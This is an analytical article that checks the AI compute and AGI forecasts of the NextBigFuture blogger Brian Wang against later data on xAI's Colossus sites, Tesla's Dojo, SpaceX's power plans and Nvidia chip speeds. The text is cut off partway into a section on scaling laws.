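# Brian Wang's coverage of AI compute at NextBigFuture, from xAI's Colossus to forecasts of AGI

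## Brian Wang, NextBigFuture and how AI compute is measured

Brian L. Wang is a Canadian-American futurist, technology analyst and venture investor who founded and writes NextBigFuture, a blog about emerging science and technology. Since 2023 the blog has closely followed the growth of AI compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model. It mainly covers Elon Musk's carmaker Tesla, AI developer xAI and rocket company SpaceX. Wang adds up the chips and electricity at a company's data centers, works out how much training they allow, and uses the result to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

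### Wang and the blog

Wang has a computer science degree and an MBA from Canadian universities and worked in information technology for about 20 years, partly as head of a consulting company, according to the *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Wang's early interest was nanotechnology. In an essay on its military uses, Wang estimated that the "nanofactory", a machine that would build products molecule by molecule, was five to fifteen years away, and considered its effects from 2011 to 2025. No nanofactory was built in those years. Wang also assumed that human-level AI would come after the nanofactory, because reverse engineering the human brain would probably require one. The compute forecasts of the 2020s don't rely on that assumption.

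Wang also has a background in forecasting. NextBigFuture's *About* page lists two years in the Good Judgment project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, and a set of 156 predictions from 2006, of which "many" came true by Wang's own count. One 2006 prediction was that someone would sell a quantum computer with more than 100 qubits, or offer commercial use of one, by the end of 2010. Wang counts it as correct because the company D-Wave sold Lockheed a 128-qubit machine for $10 million in November 2010. Many of the compute forecasts also give a number and a deadline, so other people can check them.

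The blog dates from the mid-2000s and covers space, robotics, energy, medicine and nanotechnology as well as AI. The blog listing ooh.directory counted 1,639 posts in 2023, between four and five a day, and 191 in January 2024 alone. Wang is a board member of Monte Jade West, a Silicon Valley association of technology professionals. Wang's speaker biography there gives a readership of over a million a month and ranks the site as the "#1 Science News Blog", without saying who ranked it. Van Zandt (2017), in *Next Big Future*, a review on the rating site Media Bias Fact Check updated in January 2026, lists the traffic only as "medium". Van Zandt rates the blog's factual reporting as high because of its sourcing and clean fact-check record, but calls some of its projections questionable. The rating is therefore some evidence that Wang reports present science fairly, but hardly any evidence that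 the forecasts come true.

Advertising and donations pay for the site, and Wang also sells a newsletter edition on Substack. According to the Monte Jade West biography, Wang also raises money for early-stage companies, is an angel investor and heads research for deep technology investments at a company called Allocations. The biography discloses stakes in Tesla and SpaceX but gives no amounts or date. xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, so SpaceX shareholders now own part of xAI's data centers too. If Wang still holds the stakes, the most optimistic posts are about companies Wang has money in, which is a reason to check their arithmetic, though it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

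### How Wang makes the compute posts

Most of the material in Wang's compute posts comes from other people. He gathers Musk's posts on X, keynote talks by the chip designer Nvidia, interviews with investors, trend data from the research institute Epoch AI and reports from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centers. He then adds projections.

Two articles from August 2026 show how Wang compiles other people's work. Musk had just announced that SpaceX "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, with a chance of well over 10. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, and companies now use it to describe the size of their largest AI data centers.) On August 7 Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) argued in a SemiAnalysis report, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, that the larger figure was real. On August 25 Wang (2026) wrote in *Semianalysis Shows SpaceX Has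 Everything for 10 GW 2027 AI Data Center* that the firm had confirmed that SpaceX had the resources for "the 2027 target of 10 GW", and that the rest was "a question of execution". Wang was treating the hopeful end of Musk's range as the target, although SemiAnalysis had already mostly done so in its headline. Wang's revenue figure of about $100 million a year per megawatt is also SemiAnalysis's $100 billion per gigawatt in smaller units, so his article does not add an independent estimate.

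For the projections, an earlier post is more telling. Wang (2025), in *Now is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, compared three rates of growth in compute:

- Moore's law, a doubling every two years, which gives a thousandfold increase in 20 years.
- The growth of AI computing on GPUs, the type of chip on which developers train most AI models. Wang put this at 5 times a year, or 15,000 times in six years.
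- "XAI scaling", which Wang put at 11 to 15 times every six to nine months, or 4 million to 200 million times in six years.

The first two sums are right, but the third is wrong. Six years contain eight nine-month periods, so the slowest stated rate, elevenfold every nine months, gives a factor of 214 million, which is already above the top of Wang's range. The fastest, fifteenfold every six months, gives about 130 trillion. Wang also based the rate on less than a year of xAI's history, starting in April 2024, and projected it to 2030.

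Some passages in the compute posts address an unnamed "you", in phrases such as "as you noted" and "your target". They read like a chatbot's replies to Wang's questions, copied into the post, though this is an inference that only Wang could confirm. If so, a language model did some of the calculations published under Wang's name, and it may have made errors that no one noticed.

The focus of Wang's posts has followed Musk's spending. In 2023 he wrote mostly about Dojo, the supercomputer Tesla was building with its own chips to train its driving software. In 2024 and 2025 the subject was Colossus, xAI's complex of Nvidia GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, and in 2026 it became SpaceX. The units also changed, from operations per second for Dojo to numbers of GPUs for Colossus and then gigawatts for SpaceX, so readers have to convert between them to compare forecasts from different years.

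### From chips to training compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed: the number of such operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, because both come in enormous numbers with the same prefixes: exa- for 10^18, zetta- for 10^21 and yotta- for 10^24. Wang's posts often quote the speed of a cluster, a large group of GPUs that a network joins so that they can work on one training run. What matters for the trained model is the total number of operations, and for that the length of the run matters as well:

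**Training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds**

Colossus began with roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so together they have a peak speed of 10^20 FLOPS, or 100 exaFLOPS. If they achieved 40% of that peak, they would run at 4 × 10^19 FLOPS. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

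Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, applies the same formula to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Training it took the equivalent of one V100, an older Nvidia chip, running for about 2,500 days. At 30% of the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The H100 example comes to nearly 40,000 times as much, which puts it above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI expected only a few models to have passed that level in 2025 and more than 200 by 2030.

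Outsiders usually have to guess what share of peak speed the chips achieve. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI puts the typical share at 30 to 50%. In the example, that range gives answers from 2.3 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26. When an estimate has only this kind of gap, Epoch AI treats it as accurate to within a factor of three either way. For GPT-4, where the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports, it allows a factor of about 31.

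A company's total chip count is only an upper limit on the number it can use for a training run, because some chips will be used to answer users' questions or run small experiments, and others may be used by another company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, agreed in May 2026 to use all of the capacity at the first Colossus site.

Where the data exist, Epoch AI prefers a second way to calculate the same total, because it requires no guess about the share achieved. This method multiplies the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable numbers that training sets) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. The six comes from two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training method works backward to correct the error. A model with a trillion parameters that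 trained on 50 trillion tokens would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the 90-day run. Wang starts from the chips because developers often announce those but rarely publish parameter and token counts for their newest models.

A run of this kind is pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The formula works for both stages, but reinforcement learning achieves a smaller share of peak speed because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, a slow process that leaves a lot of their arithmetic capacity idle. If the 100,000 H100s ran reinforcement learning for another 90 days at 12% of peak speed, they would add only 0.9 × 10^26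 FLOP, so doubling the time on the same cluster would raise the total by less than a third.

### Why the same chip has several speeds

The figure of 10^15 FLOPS for an H100 is one of several that Nvidia publishes. Precision is the number of bits that a chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits a chip can do more operations per second, at the price of coarser numbers. A second setting, sparsity, doubles the listed speed again, but only for networks in which a regular pattern of values is zero, so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training doesn't use it. These are the H100's speeds according to the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, in trillions of operations per second:

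| Precision | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | about 990 | 1,979 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 1,979 | 3,958 |

One chip's advertised speed can therefore vary fourfold, and a cluster of 100,000 chips can be rated at either 100 or 400 exaFLOPS. Nvidia (2024) lists the speeds with sparsity in its datasheet and notes in a footnote that they are half as high without it.

Comparisons between generations of chips mix gains from better hardware with gains from lower-precision number formats. Nvidia reports in its technical description of the H100 that each of the chip's processing units does matrix arithmetic twice as fast as in the older A100 at the same precision, and four times as fast when the H100 uses FP8 and the A100 uses 16 bits. Better hardware and the change of number format each contribute a factor of two to the fourfold gain. A developer who can train in FP8 without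 harming the model does finish sooner, but a growth curve that starts in BF16 and ends in FP8, or in the 4-bit FP4 format of newer chips, overstates how much faster training will get. Epoch AI's database doesn't solve this problem, because it counts every operation equally regardless of precision.

In the February 2025 post, Wang expected 2 × 10^22 FLOPS by the end of that year, for use in training in 2026, but didn't specify the precision. That is equivalent to 20 million H100s at the BF16 speed without sparsity, or five million at FP8 with sparsity. For 2027 or 2028, Wang suggested 10^25 FLOPS, with data centers of 10 million chips and two more major chip upgrades. Unless Wang meant the total for many such data centers, each chip would have to run at 10^18 FLOPS, about 250 times the fastest speed in the H100 table, and no plausible choice of precision would account for that difference.

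### Why power limits a site

Chips need electricity, and so does everything around them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page for GPU clusters gives a formula for peak power:

**Power = power per chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE**

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The system overhead of 1.82 covers the processors, network switches and storage in the servers. It comes from an Nvidia server that draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which its eight GPUs account for 5.6. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole facility, including cooling, divided by the power of its computers. It averaged 1.14 at specialized AI data centers in 2023. The 100,000 H100s in the example therefore need 70 megawatts, and the whole site needs about 145. A one-gigawatt site can power about 690,000 H100s.

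Cooling can limit a data center's computing capacity before electricity does. Epoch AI (2026) projected that the second Colossus site would have enough electrical equipment for 1.5 gigawatts of computers but permanent cooling for only about 1.39 gigawatts, with mobile coolers making up the rest.

A gigawatt supports more compute over time, though, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's figures for the first Colossus site imply 1.23 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, and its projection for the second implies 0.84. The general trend is slower than those two figures suggest. Operations per second per watt improve by a factor of about 1.26 a year, doubling in three years. Any faster growth in compute has to come mostly from new power. At Wang's slowest rate for xAI, elevenfold every nine months, power would have to grow about ninefold in the same time, and a 145-megawatt cluster would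 need more than 12 gigawatts after a year and a half. Lower precision would reduce this growth in power on paper, because the same chips would be rated as faster.

### From compute to AGI

Wang's forecasts start from these quantities. Chips and power determine the training compute, and a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of earlier training runs, converts that compute into an expected loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from correct. Wang takes a lower loss to mean a more intelligent model, and uses the growth rate of compute to estimate the year in which AI will reach human-level intelligence. In February 2025 Wang expected xAI's Grok 4 to be a "debatable AGI" that same year, followed by clear AGI in 2026 and clear superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans in practically every field) in 2027. Calculating compute from chips and power is multiplication,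 but the step from compute to loss relies on a statistical fit, and the step from loss to intelligence relies on a judgment about what prediction error measures. Errors at any step affect the forecast date.

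## What Wang forecast for Colossus and Dojo, and what was built

Wang's forecasts of chip counts and power are the easiest to check, because company filings, satellite images and utility estimates show roughly what Musk's companies had running on a given date. The companies reached most of the levels Wang named, but usually months late, and the computing speed he expected from Dojo came instead from Nvidia chips at xAI.

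### Dojo

Dojo, Tesla's supercomputer for training driving software, ran on the company's own D1 chip. In early posts, Wang forecast that it would reach 100 exaFLOPS by late 2024 and a zettaFLOPS, ten times as much, soon afterward. Musk was less confident, and in January 2024 he called the project a "long shot", according to The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project*. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, quotes a post from that June in which Musk said half of Tesla's roughly $10 billion in AI spending that year was internal, mainly for the computers and sensors in the cars, "plus Dojo". Tesla was buying from Nvidia for its large training clusters.

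A Musk company did have 100 exaFLOPS by late 2024, but it was xAI rather than Tesla. xAI's first 100,000 Nvidia H100s reach that speed at 16 bits. The zettaFLOPS came in June 2026, when the second Colossus site reached the speed of about 1.1 million H100s, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Wang deserves little credit for the first match, since the forecast depended on Tesla's chip competing with Nvidia's.

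In April 2025 Wang described a scenario in which Tesla would make 500,000 Dojo 2 chips and rank second only to Nvidia. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team four months later. Musk said it made no sense to develop two chip designs in parallel, and that Tesla would concentrate on its AI5 and AI6 chips, which are mainly for running models in cars and robots but "at least pretty good for training". About 20 members of the team had already left, many of them for DensityAI, a startup founded by Dojo's former head. Wang could not have foreseen this by multiplying chips by speed, because the number of chips depended on whether Tesla's management wanted to keep the project. In January 2026 Musk wrote on X that Tesla would restart work on a third Dojo chip, this time for computers in space.

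### The first Colossus and the 32,000-GPU claim

xAI switched on Colossus over the first weekend of September 2024. Musk wrote that the work had taken 122 days from start to finish. The Memphis utility expected the site to draw up to 150 megawatts, Hetzner reported, which is close to the 145 that Epoch AI's formula gives for 100,000 H100s. xAI had trained its previous model, Grok 2, on only about 15,000 of them, so it now had to make nearly seven times as many chips work together.

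In December 2024 Wang relayed the investor Gavin Baker's claim that xAI's rivals had thought it impossible to build a cluster of more than about 32,000 H100s. Training on a cluster that large is hard because its GPUs have to keep exchanging data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers split each copy of the model across a group of GPUs. Many groups train at once, each calculating parameter changes from different text, and they all average their changes before any group starts the next step. The network has to carry terabytes of data at each of many thousands of steps, and the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest.

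Breakdowns also become more frequent. If a GPU failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 32,000 would lose one about every 80 minutes and a cluster of 100,000 one every 26 minutes. Each failure can stop the run until the software finds a replacement chip and reloads a saved copy of the model. These losses grow steadily with the size of the cluster, with no sudden jump at 32,000. Better network equipment and software raise the practical limit.

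*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) calls the first Colossus a "single-coherent cluster". Its GPUs form a single cluster because the network connecting them is fast enough for one training run to use them all. The word "coherent" can mislead, because in computing it usually describes processors that share one memory, while each GPU in Colossus has its own memory and sends copies of its results to the others.

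Baker's claim is hard to test because companies rarely publish what their engineers consider impossible. However, Epoch AI estimates that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, three weeks before Colossus started. That makes it unlikely that every rival was planning around a limit of 32,000 chips, though it doesn't prove that anyone had trained a model on more than that, since Google may have divided the capacity among many jobs. Colossus held the record for less than ten months, until Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it in June 2025 with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s.

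### The dated forecasts for Colossus

Wang published his main forecasts for Colossus between August 2024 and August 2025. The outcomes in the table are sums for the two Colossus sites. The Colossus 1 figures come from a September 2025 count by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues of about 200,000 H100s and H200s, 30,000 of the newer GB200s, and 300 megawatts. The Colossus 2 figures come from Epoch AI's timeline, which combines satellite images with chip counts from SpaceX's stock market filing. It shows 110,000 GB200s at the site in October 2025, with 110,000 GB300s added by April 2026 and another 220,000 by June. The GB200 is a version of Nvidia's B200, and the GB300 is a version of the B200's successor. The last row uses SpaceX's own total.

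| Wang's post | Forecast | Actual level at that time | When the sites reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 300,000 B200s in mid-2025 | about 30,000 | between April and June 2026 |
| February 2025 | 400,000 GPUs by mid-2025 | about 230,000 | between January and April 2026 |
| February 2025 | one million GPUs by the end of 2025 | about 340,000 | not by June 2026 (about 670,000) |
| February 2025 | 1.2 gigawatts by the end of 2025 | about 0.54 | June 2026 |
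| August 2025 | one gigawatt by January 2026 | about 0.54 | between April and June 2026 |
| August 2025 | three gigawatts by mid to late 2026 | 1.7 at the end of September | not by the end of September 2026 |

Wang accurately reported in August 2025 that 230,000 GPUs were running. His forecasts were too early, by about ten months to a year for the B200s, seven to ten months for the 400,000 GPUs, and three to six months for the power levels that xAI had reached by June 2026. His forecast of a million GPUs looks better if each newer chip counts as two and a half H100s, its equivalent in speed, although he was forecasting the number of physical GPUs. Measured in H100 equivalents, the two sites passed a million in the spring of 2026, a few months late.

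These delays matter more for an AGI forecast than for ordinary construction because Wang assumed that xAI's compute would grow at least elevenfold every nine months. At that rate, a cluster nine months late would leave xAI with less than a tenth of the expected compute on the forecast date.

### The gigawatt announcement

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, which would have made Wang's forecast for that month correct. Epoch AI's researchers replied with a satellite image. According to *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* in Tom's Hardware, they found only about 350 megawatts of cooling.

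Cooling is a good test because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and satellites can photograph the outdoor equipment that removes it. Researchers count the chillers and fans and multiply by the capacity of each type. The first 121 chillers at Colossus 2, for example, could support about 200 megawatts of computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the 350-megawatt estimate were too low by that factor, the true value would be 490 megawatts, still less than half of what Musk had announced.

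SpaceX's own figures also support the researchers. According to the filing, Colossus 2 has a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts and a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts. Epoch AI dates the second cluster to about April 2026. It currently estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of IT power in January. That figure covers only the computers, and cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40%. By June the site had 946 megawatts of IT power, so the whole facility had probably passed one gigawatt.

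Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2 was also too early. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the site would pass one gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, a month after Wang's date. Satellite images were much more reliable for measuring what xAI had already installed than for predicting what it would install next.

The deadline for Wang's forecast of three gigawatts is the end of 2026, if "late" is read generously. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of "nameplate" compute capacity across the company on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). That figure is higher than the estimated 1.25 gigawatts of IT power at the two Colossus sites, possibly because SpaceX included cooling or added computers over the summer. On November 29, Musk wrote that a new grid connection from the Tennessee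 Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, was adding almost another gigawatt at Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has not confirmed the amount or given a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Even with a full extra gigawatt and enough chips to use it, SpaceX would have about 2.7 gigawatts.

### Turbines, batteries and the pollution dispute

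xAI built quickly partly because it didn't wait for the grid. A new data center normally joins a queue for a connection and opens when the utility can supply it. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and made its own electricity. For Colossus 2 it put them just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In mid-May 2026 they supplied all of the site's power, according to the data center tracker Cleanview, which counted about 59 turbines with a total capacity of 1.3 gigawatts.

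Wang also gives a large role to Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate at full power but repeatedly pause together to exchange results, so the load can swing sharply within seconds. Turbines respond too slowly to follow these swings, so batteries make up the difference. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, enough to run the present computers for about six hours.

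The posts treat the turbines as a sign of speed and leave out the dispute over their pollution. Mississippi's environmental regulator lets trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without an air permit because it considers them mobile. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the plant, argues that federal law counts them as stationary because they can't move under their own power. In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 gigawatts, and the center appealed the following month. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has found that xAI ran turbines in violation of federal law. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the Justice Department has intervened in a federal lawsuit under the Clean Air Act to keep the plant running.

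The dispute also matters for compute forecasts, because a court order against the turbines could have shut down Colossus 2 while they supplied all of its power. SpaceX lists injunctions and revoked permits as a risk to its AI business, but Wang does not account for this risk in his forecasts.

### Rival sites

Wang has also compared Colossus with sites that OpenAI and Meta use. He put Prometheus, Meta's data center in New Albany, Ohio, at 1,020 megawatts, while TechSpot cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 691 megawatts. Epoch AI had expected Prometheus to pass a gigawatt in May 2026, so Wang's number may be the capacity of the finished site. Comparing one company's plans with another's working computers can change the ranking, as can measuring IT power instead of facility power.

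In its November 2026 ranking by current IT power, Epoch AI put New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 second with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third with 824. The margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the true order of the three could easily be different. By planned size, Colossus 2 was fifth at 1,531 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was first, with 2,263 megawatts due in 2028.

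### The lease to Anthropic

SpaceX has owned both Colossus sites since it bought xAI on February 2, 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that the first site, which Anthropic leased in full in May, had more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. Anthropic needed the capacity because it had planned for tenfold growth, but its usage and revenue were growing at an 80-fold annual rate.

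The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's filing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The contract covers capacity at both sites, and by June Anthropic was also using Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5.

The lease undermines Wang's method of predicting how intelligent models will be from the number of chips. His forecasts for Grok count all the compute Musk's companies own as available for Musk's models, which was roughly true in 2024. Since May 2026, however, Anthropic, a competitor, has leased the whole first site and part of the second. More capacity at Colossus can now improve Claude models or just increase rental income, without improving Grok.

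### Ten gigawatts in 2027

Wang wrote in August 2026 that SpaceX has the money, power, sites and chips to add 10 gigawatts in 2027. That would be nearly ten times the pace of Colossus 2, which grew by about 700 megawatts of IT power in the eight months to June 2026. Epoch AI puts the cost of the site at $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 10 gigawatts would cost almost $380 billion. It would also require more than four million chips like those in Memphis.

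Funding is therefore a harder problem than Wang implies when he says SpaceX "can fund the build." Anthropic's full fee is $15 billion a year, about 4% of the cost. Wang's figure of $100 million in revenue per megawatt doesn't apply to SpaceX's rental income, because it describes what AI labs can earn by selling access to their models. SpaceX collects less per megawatt. Even if Anthropic's fee paid for Colossus 1 alone, it would be about $50 million per megawatt a year.

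The evidence on construction is more favorable. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction and had raised its 2027 goal to about 13 gigawatts. One new building in Memphis was being built in about five months. They had identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts, but only a little over 8 gigawatts of power supply under Musk's control. By this count, which comes from the firm Wang relied on, SpaceX did not yet have enough power even for the original target.

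The largest proposed site is also uncertain. On November 27 Musk named a planned campus in Cochise County, Arizona, Colossus 3. SpaceX has requested up to 6 gigawatts for it. The county had scheduled a vote for December 9, and the state's attorney general asked it to wait, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The buildings already under construction would roughly triple SpaceX's capacity. Reaching 10 gigawatts in 2027 would take several more sites on a similar schedule, and chips and power would have to arrive on time at each.

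### Data centers in orbit

In a March 2026 post, Wang gives a timeline for moving AI computing into space. SpaceX would launch 20,000 to 100,000 satellites with 140 kilowatts each, which he says would total "tens" of gigawatts. The correct total is 2.8 to 14 gigawatts, and reaching 20 gigawatts would take about 143,000 satellites.

The size of each satellite also limits what the fleet could do. Colossus 2 uses about 2.15 kilowatts per GPU, including the rest of the server, so a 140-kilowatt satellite could run about 65 GPUs. Training a model on 32,000 GPUs would take nearly 500 satellites, which would have to exchange terabytes of results at every training step while moving in orbit. Answering users' questions would be much easier, because a satellite with 65 GPUs could hold a complete model and run it largely on its own.

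## How Wang turns chips into a forecast of intelligence

In a February 2025 post on a "path to 1000 IQ", Wang uses his chip counts to forecast machine intelligence. He starts from the cluster that trained xAI's Grok 3 and projects 100 million times as much compute by 2030. He uses a scaling law to estimate how far that growth would lower the model's loss, then applies another rule to convert the lower loss into an IQ of 900 to 1,200. Several of his hardware figures are far too high, but they affect the result much less than the rule for converting loss into IQ.

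### How much faster a B200 is

Wang counted an H100 at 4 petaFLOPS (4 × 10^15 operations per second) and its successor, the B200, at 20, a fivefold gain, but the two speeds are at different precisions. Nvidia lists almost 4 petaFLOPS for the H100 at 8 bits. For the GB200 board, which carries two B200s, it lists 40 petaFLOPS at 4 bits, or 20 per chip. Both figures also assume sparsity, which doubles the listed speed but isn't used in ordinary training. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, call quoting speeds with sparsity the first rule of "Jensen math", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

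Without sparsity, the speeds in petaFLOPS per chip are:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Wang's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | none | 4 |
| B200 | 2.25–2.5 | 4.5–5 | 9–10 | 20 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 50 |

The higher B200 speeds are for the GB200 version. At 16 bits, a B200 in an ordinary server is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Grok 3's cluster had roughly 100,000 H100s, so a million B200s would be about 23 times as fast as that cluster. If each B200 were five times as fast as an H100, as Wang assumes, they would be 50 times as fast. His post gives both 20 and 50, and 20 is close to the like-for-like figure of 23.

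An Nvidia projection supports a figure in between. The company expects about 32,800 B200s in GB200 racks to train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as the same number of H100s, partly because a GB200 rack links 72 chips directly, compared with eight in an H100 server, so the chips spend less time waiting for data. At that rate, a million B200s would be worth 40 of Grok 3's clusters. However, Nvidia sells these chips, and its projection is for a type of model that benefits especially from fast links.

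Wang also allowed too little electricity. He assumed 1.2 gigawatts for a million chips, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Nvidia plans for 100 megawatts to run 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts each including power for the rest of the site. At that rate, 1.2 gigawatts could run 480,000 Rubin chips.

### Nvidia's roadmap

Wang's forecast for later years depends on how quickly Nvidia improves its chips. In March 2025 the company announced more details of Rubin, due in 2026, and Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. Wang wrote that Rubin Ultra would have "21X the B200", but his own figures for single chips make it five times as fast. *Nvidia Roadmap to Gigawatt AI Data Centers* (NextBigFuture, 2025) lists 20 petaFLOPS for Blackwell, the B200's generation, 50 for Rubin and 100 for Rubin Ultra.

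The 21 comes from comparing whole racks, the cabinets in which Nvidia sells linked chips. Nvidia claimed that a Rubin Ultra rack would have 14 times the performance of a Blackwell Ultra rack, which has 1.5 times the performance of a B200 rack. Multiplying the two gives 21. The racks' speeds also give a ratio of about 21. A B200 rack reaches 0.72 exaFLOPS at 4 bits without sparsity, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* gives 15 exaFLOPS for the Rubin Ultra rack.

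But the Rubin Ultra rack also has four times as many dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It holds twice as many chips, and each chip has four dies instead of the B200's two. That makes 576 dies, compared with 144 in the B200 rack. The 21-fold gain is therefore only about fivefold per die. At 8 bits, the gain is 14-fold, or 3.5-fold per die.

The larger rack also draws more power, which Huang put at 600 kilowatts, according to DatacenterDynamics, compared with about 120 for a B200 rack. For the same electricity, Rubin Ultra would therefore be about four times as fast as the B200 at 4 bits and just under three times as fast at 8 bits. These ratios are more useful than the factor of 21 for predicting what a data center can do with a given power supply.

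Nvidia changed the plan in 2026. In 2025, "NVL576" was the name of the 576-die rack. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, explain that it now refers to eight linked racks with 72 Rubin Ultra chips each. That system has four times as many dies as the one Wang wrote about, and Patel et al. expect Nvidia to make only a few, for testing. The single large rack, a design called Kyber, is now called NVL144.

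Kyber may also be late. According to James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that problems with a circuit board inside the rack had delayed it to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was "intact", but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that the company did not address the reported delay. Nvidia also plans to sell Rubin Ultra in its existing type of rack, so the chip could still arrive in 2027, but without the rack that gave Wang his 21-fold gain.

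Rubin is already on sale. Tom's Hardware reported at its launch that Rubin trains 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 4-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, it is only 1.6 times as fast. Nvidia projects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month will take a quarter as many Rubins as B200s. Wang has given 100 petaFLOPS as the speed of a single Rubin, but that is Nvidia's figure for a board with two.

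### The factors behind 100 million

Wang's growth in compute by 2030 is the product of four numbers:

**200 (more chips) × 250 (faster chips) × 1,000 (custom hardware) × 2 (assumed) = 100 million**

The increase in the number of chips has the best support. A cluster 200 times the size of Grok 3's would have 20 million chips. The number of GPUs at the two Colossus sites roughly tripled each year up to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 20 million in 2029. The obstacle is power, because 20 million chips at 2.5 kilowatts each need 50 gigawatts, about 30 times the capacity that SpaceX reported at the end of September 2026.

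Known chip speeds account for only part of the factor of 250. Wang counts an H100 as 4 petaFLOPS, so a chip 250 times as fast would run at one exaFLOPS. Rubin Ultra, at 100 petaFLOPS, would be 25 times as fast, but much of that gain comes from lower precision. At 16 bits, Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100, and Rubin Ultra, with twice as many dies, might be eight times as fast. The remaining gain would have to come from Feynman, the generation planned for 2028, and later generations. Nvidia has not said how fast Feynman will be, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*.

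The factor of 1,000 for custom hardware is speculation. Wang multiplies it by the factor of 250, so each chip in 2030 would have to match 250,000 H100s, more than the whole first Colossus site. Operations per watt usually triple in five years, so chips like these would require a complete break from that trend. Tesla closed its Dojo project six months after the post.

The first three factors give 50 million. Wang assumed a final factor of two so that the total would reach 100 million. Without the two unsupported factors, compute would grow 50,000-fold.

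### From compute to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.78, for example, means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 5.9 equally likely tokens, because e^1.78 is about 5.9.

Wang's scaling law is a simple power law, where L is the loss and C the training compute:

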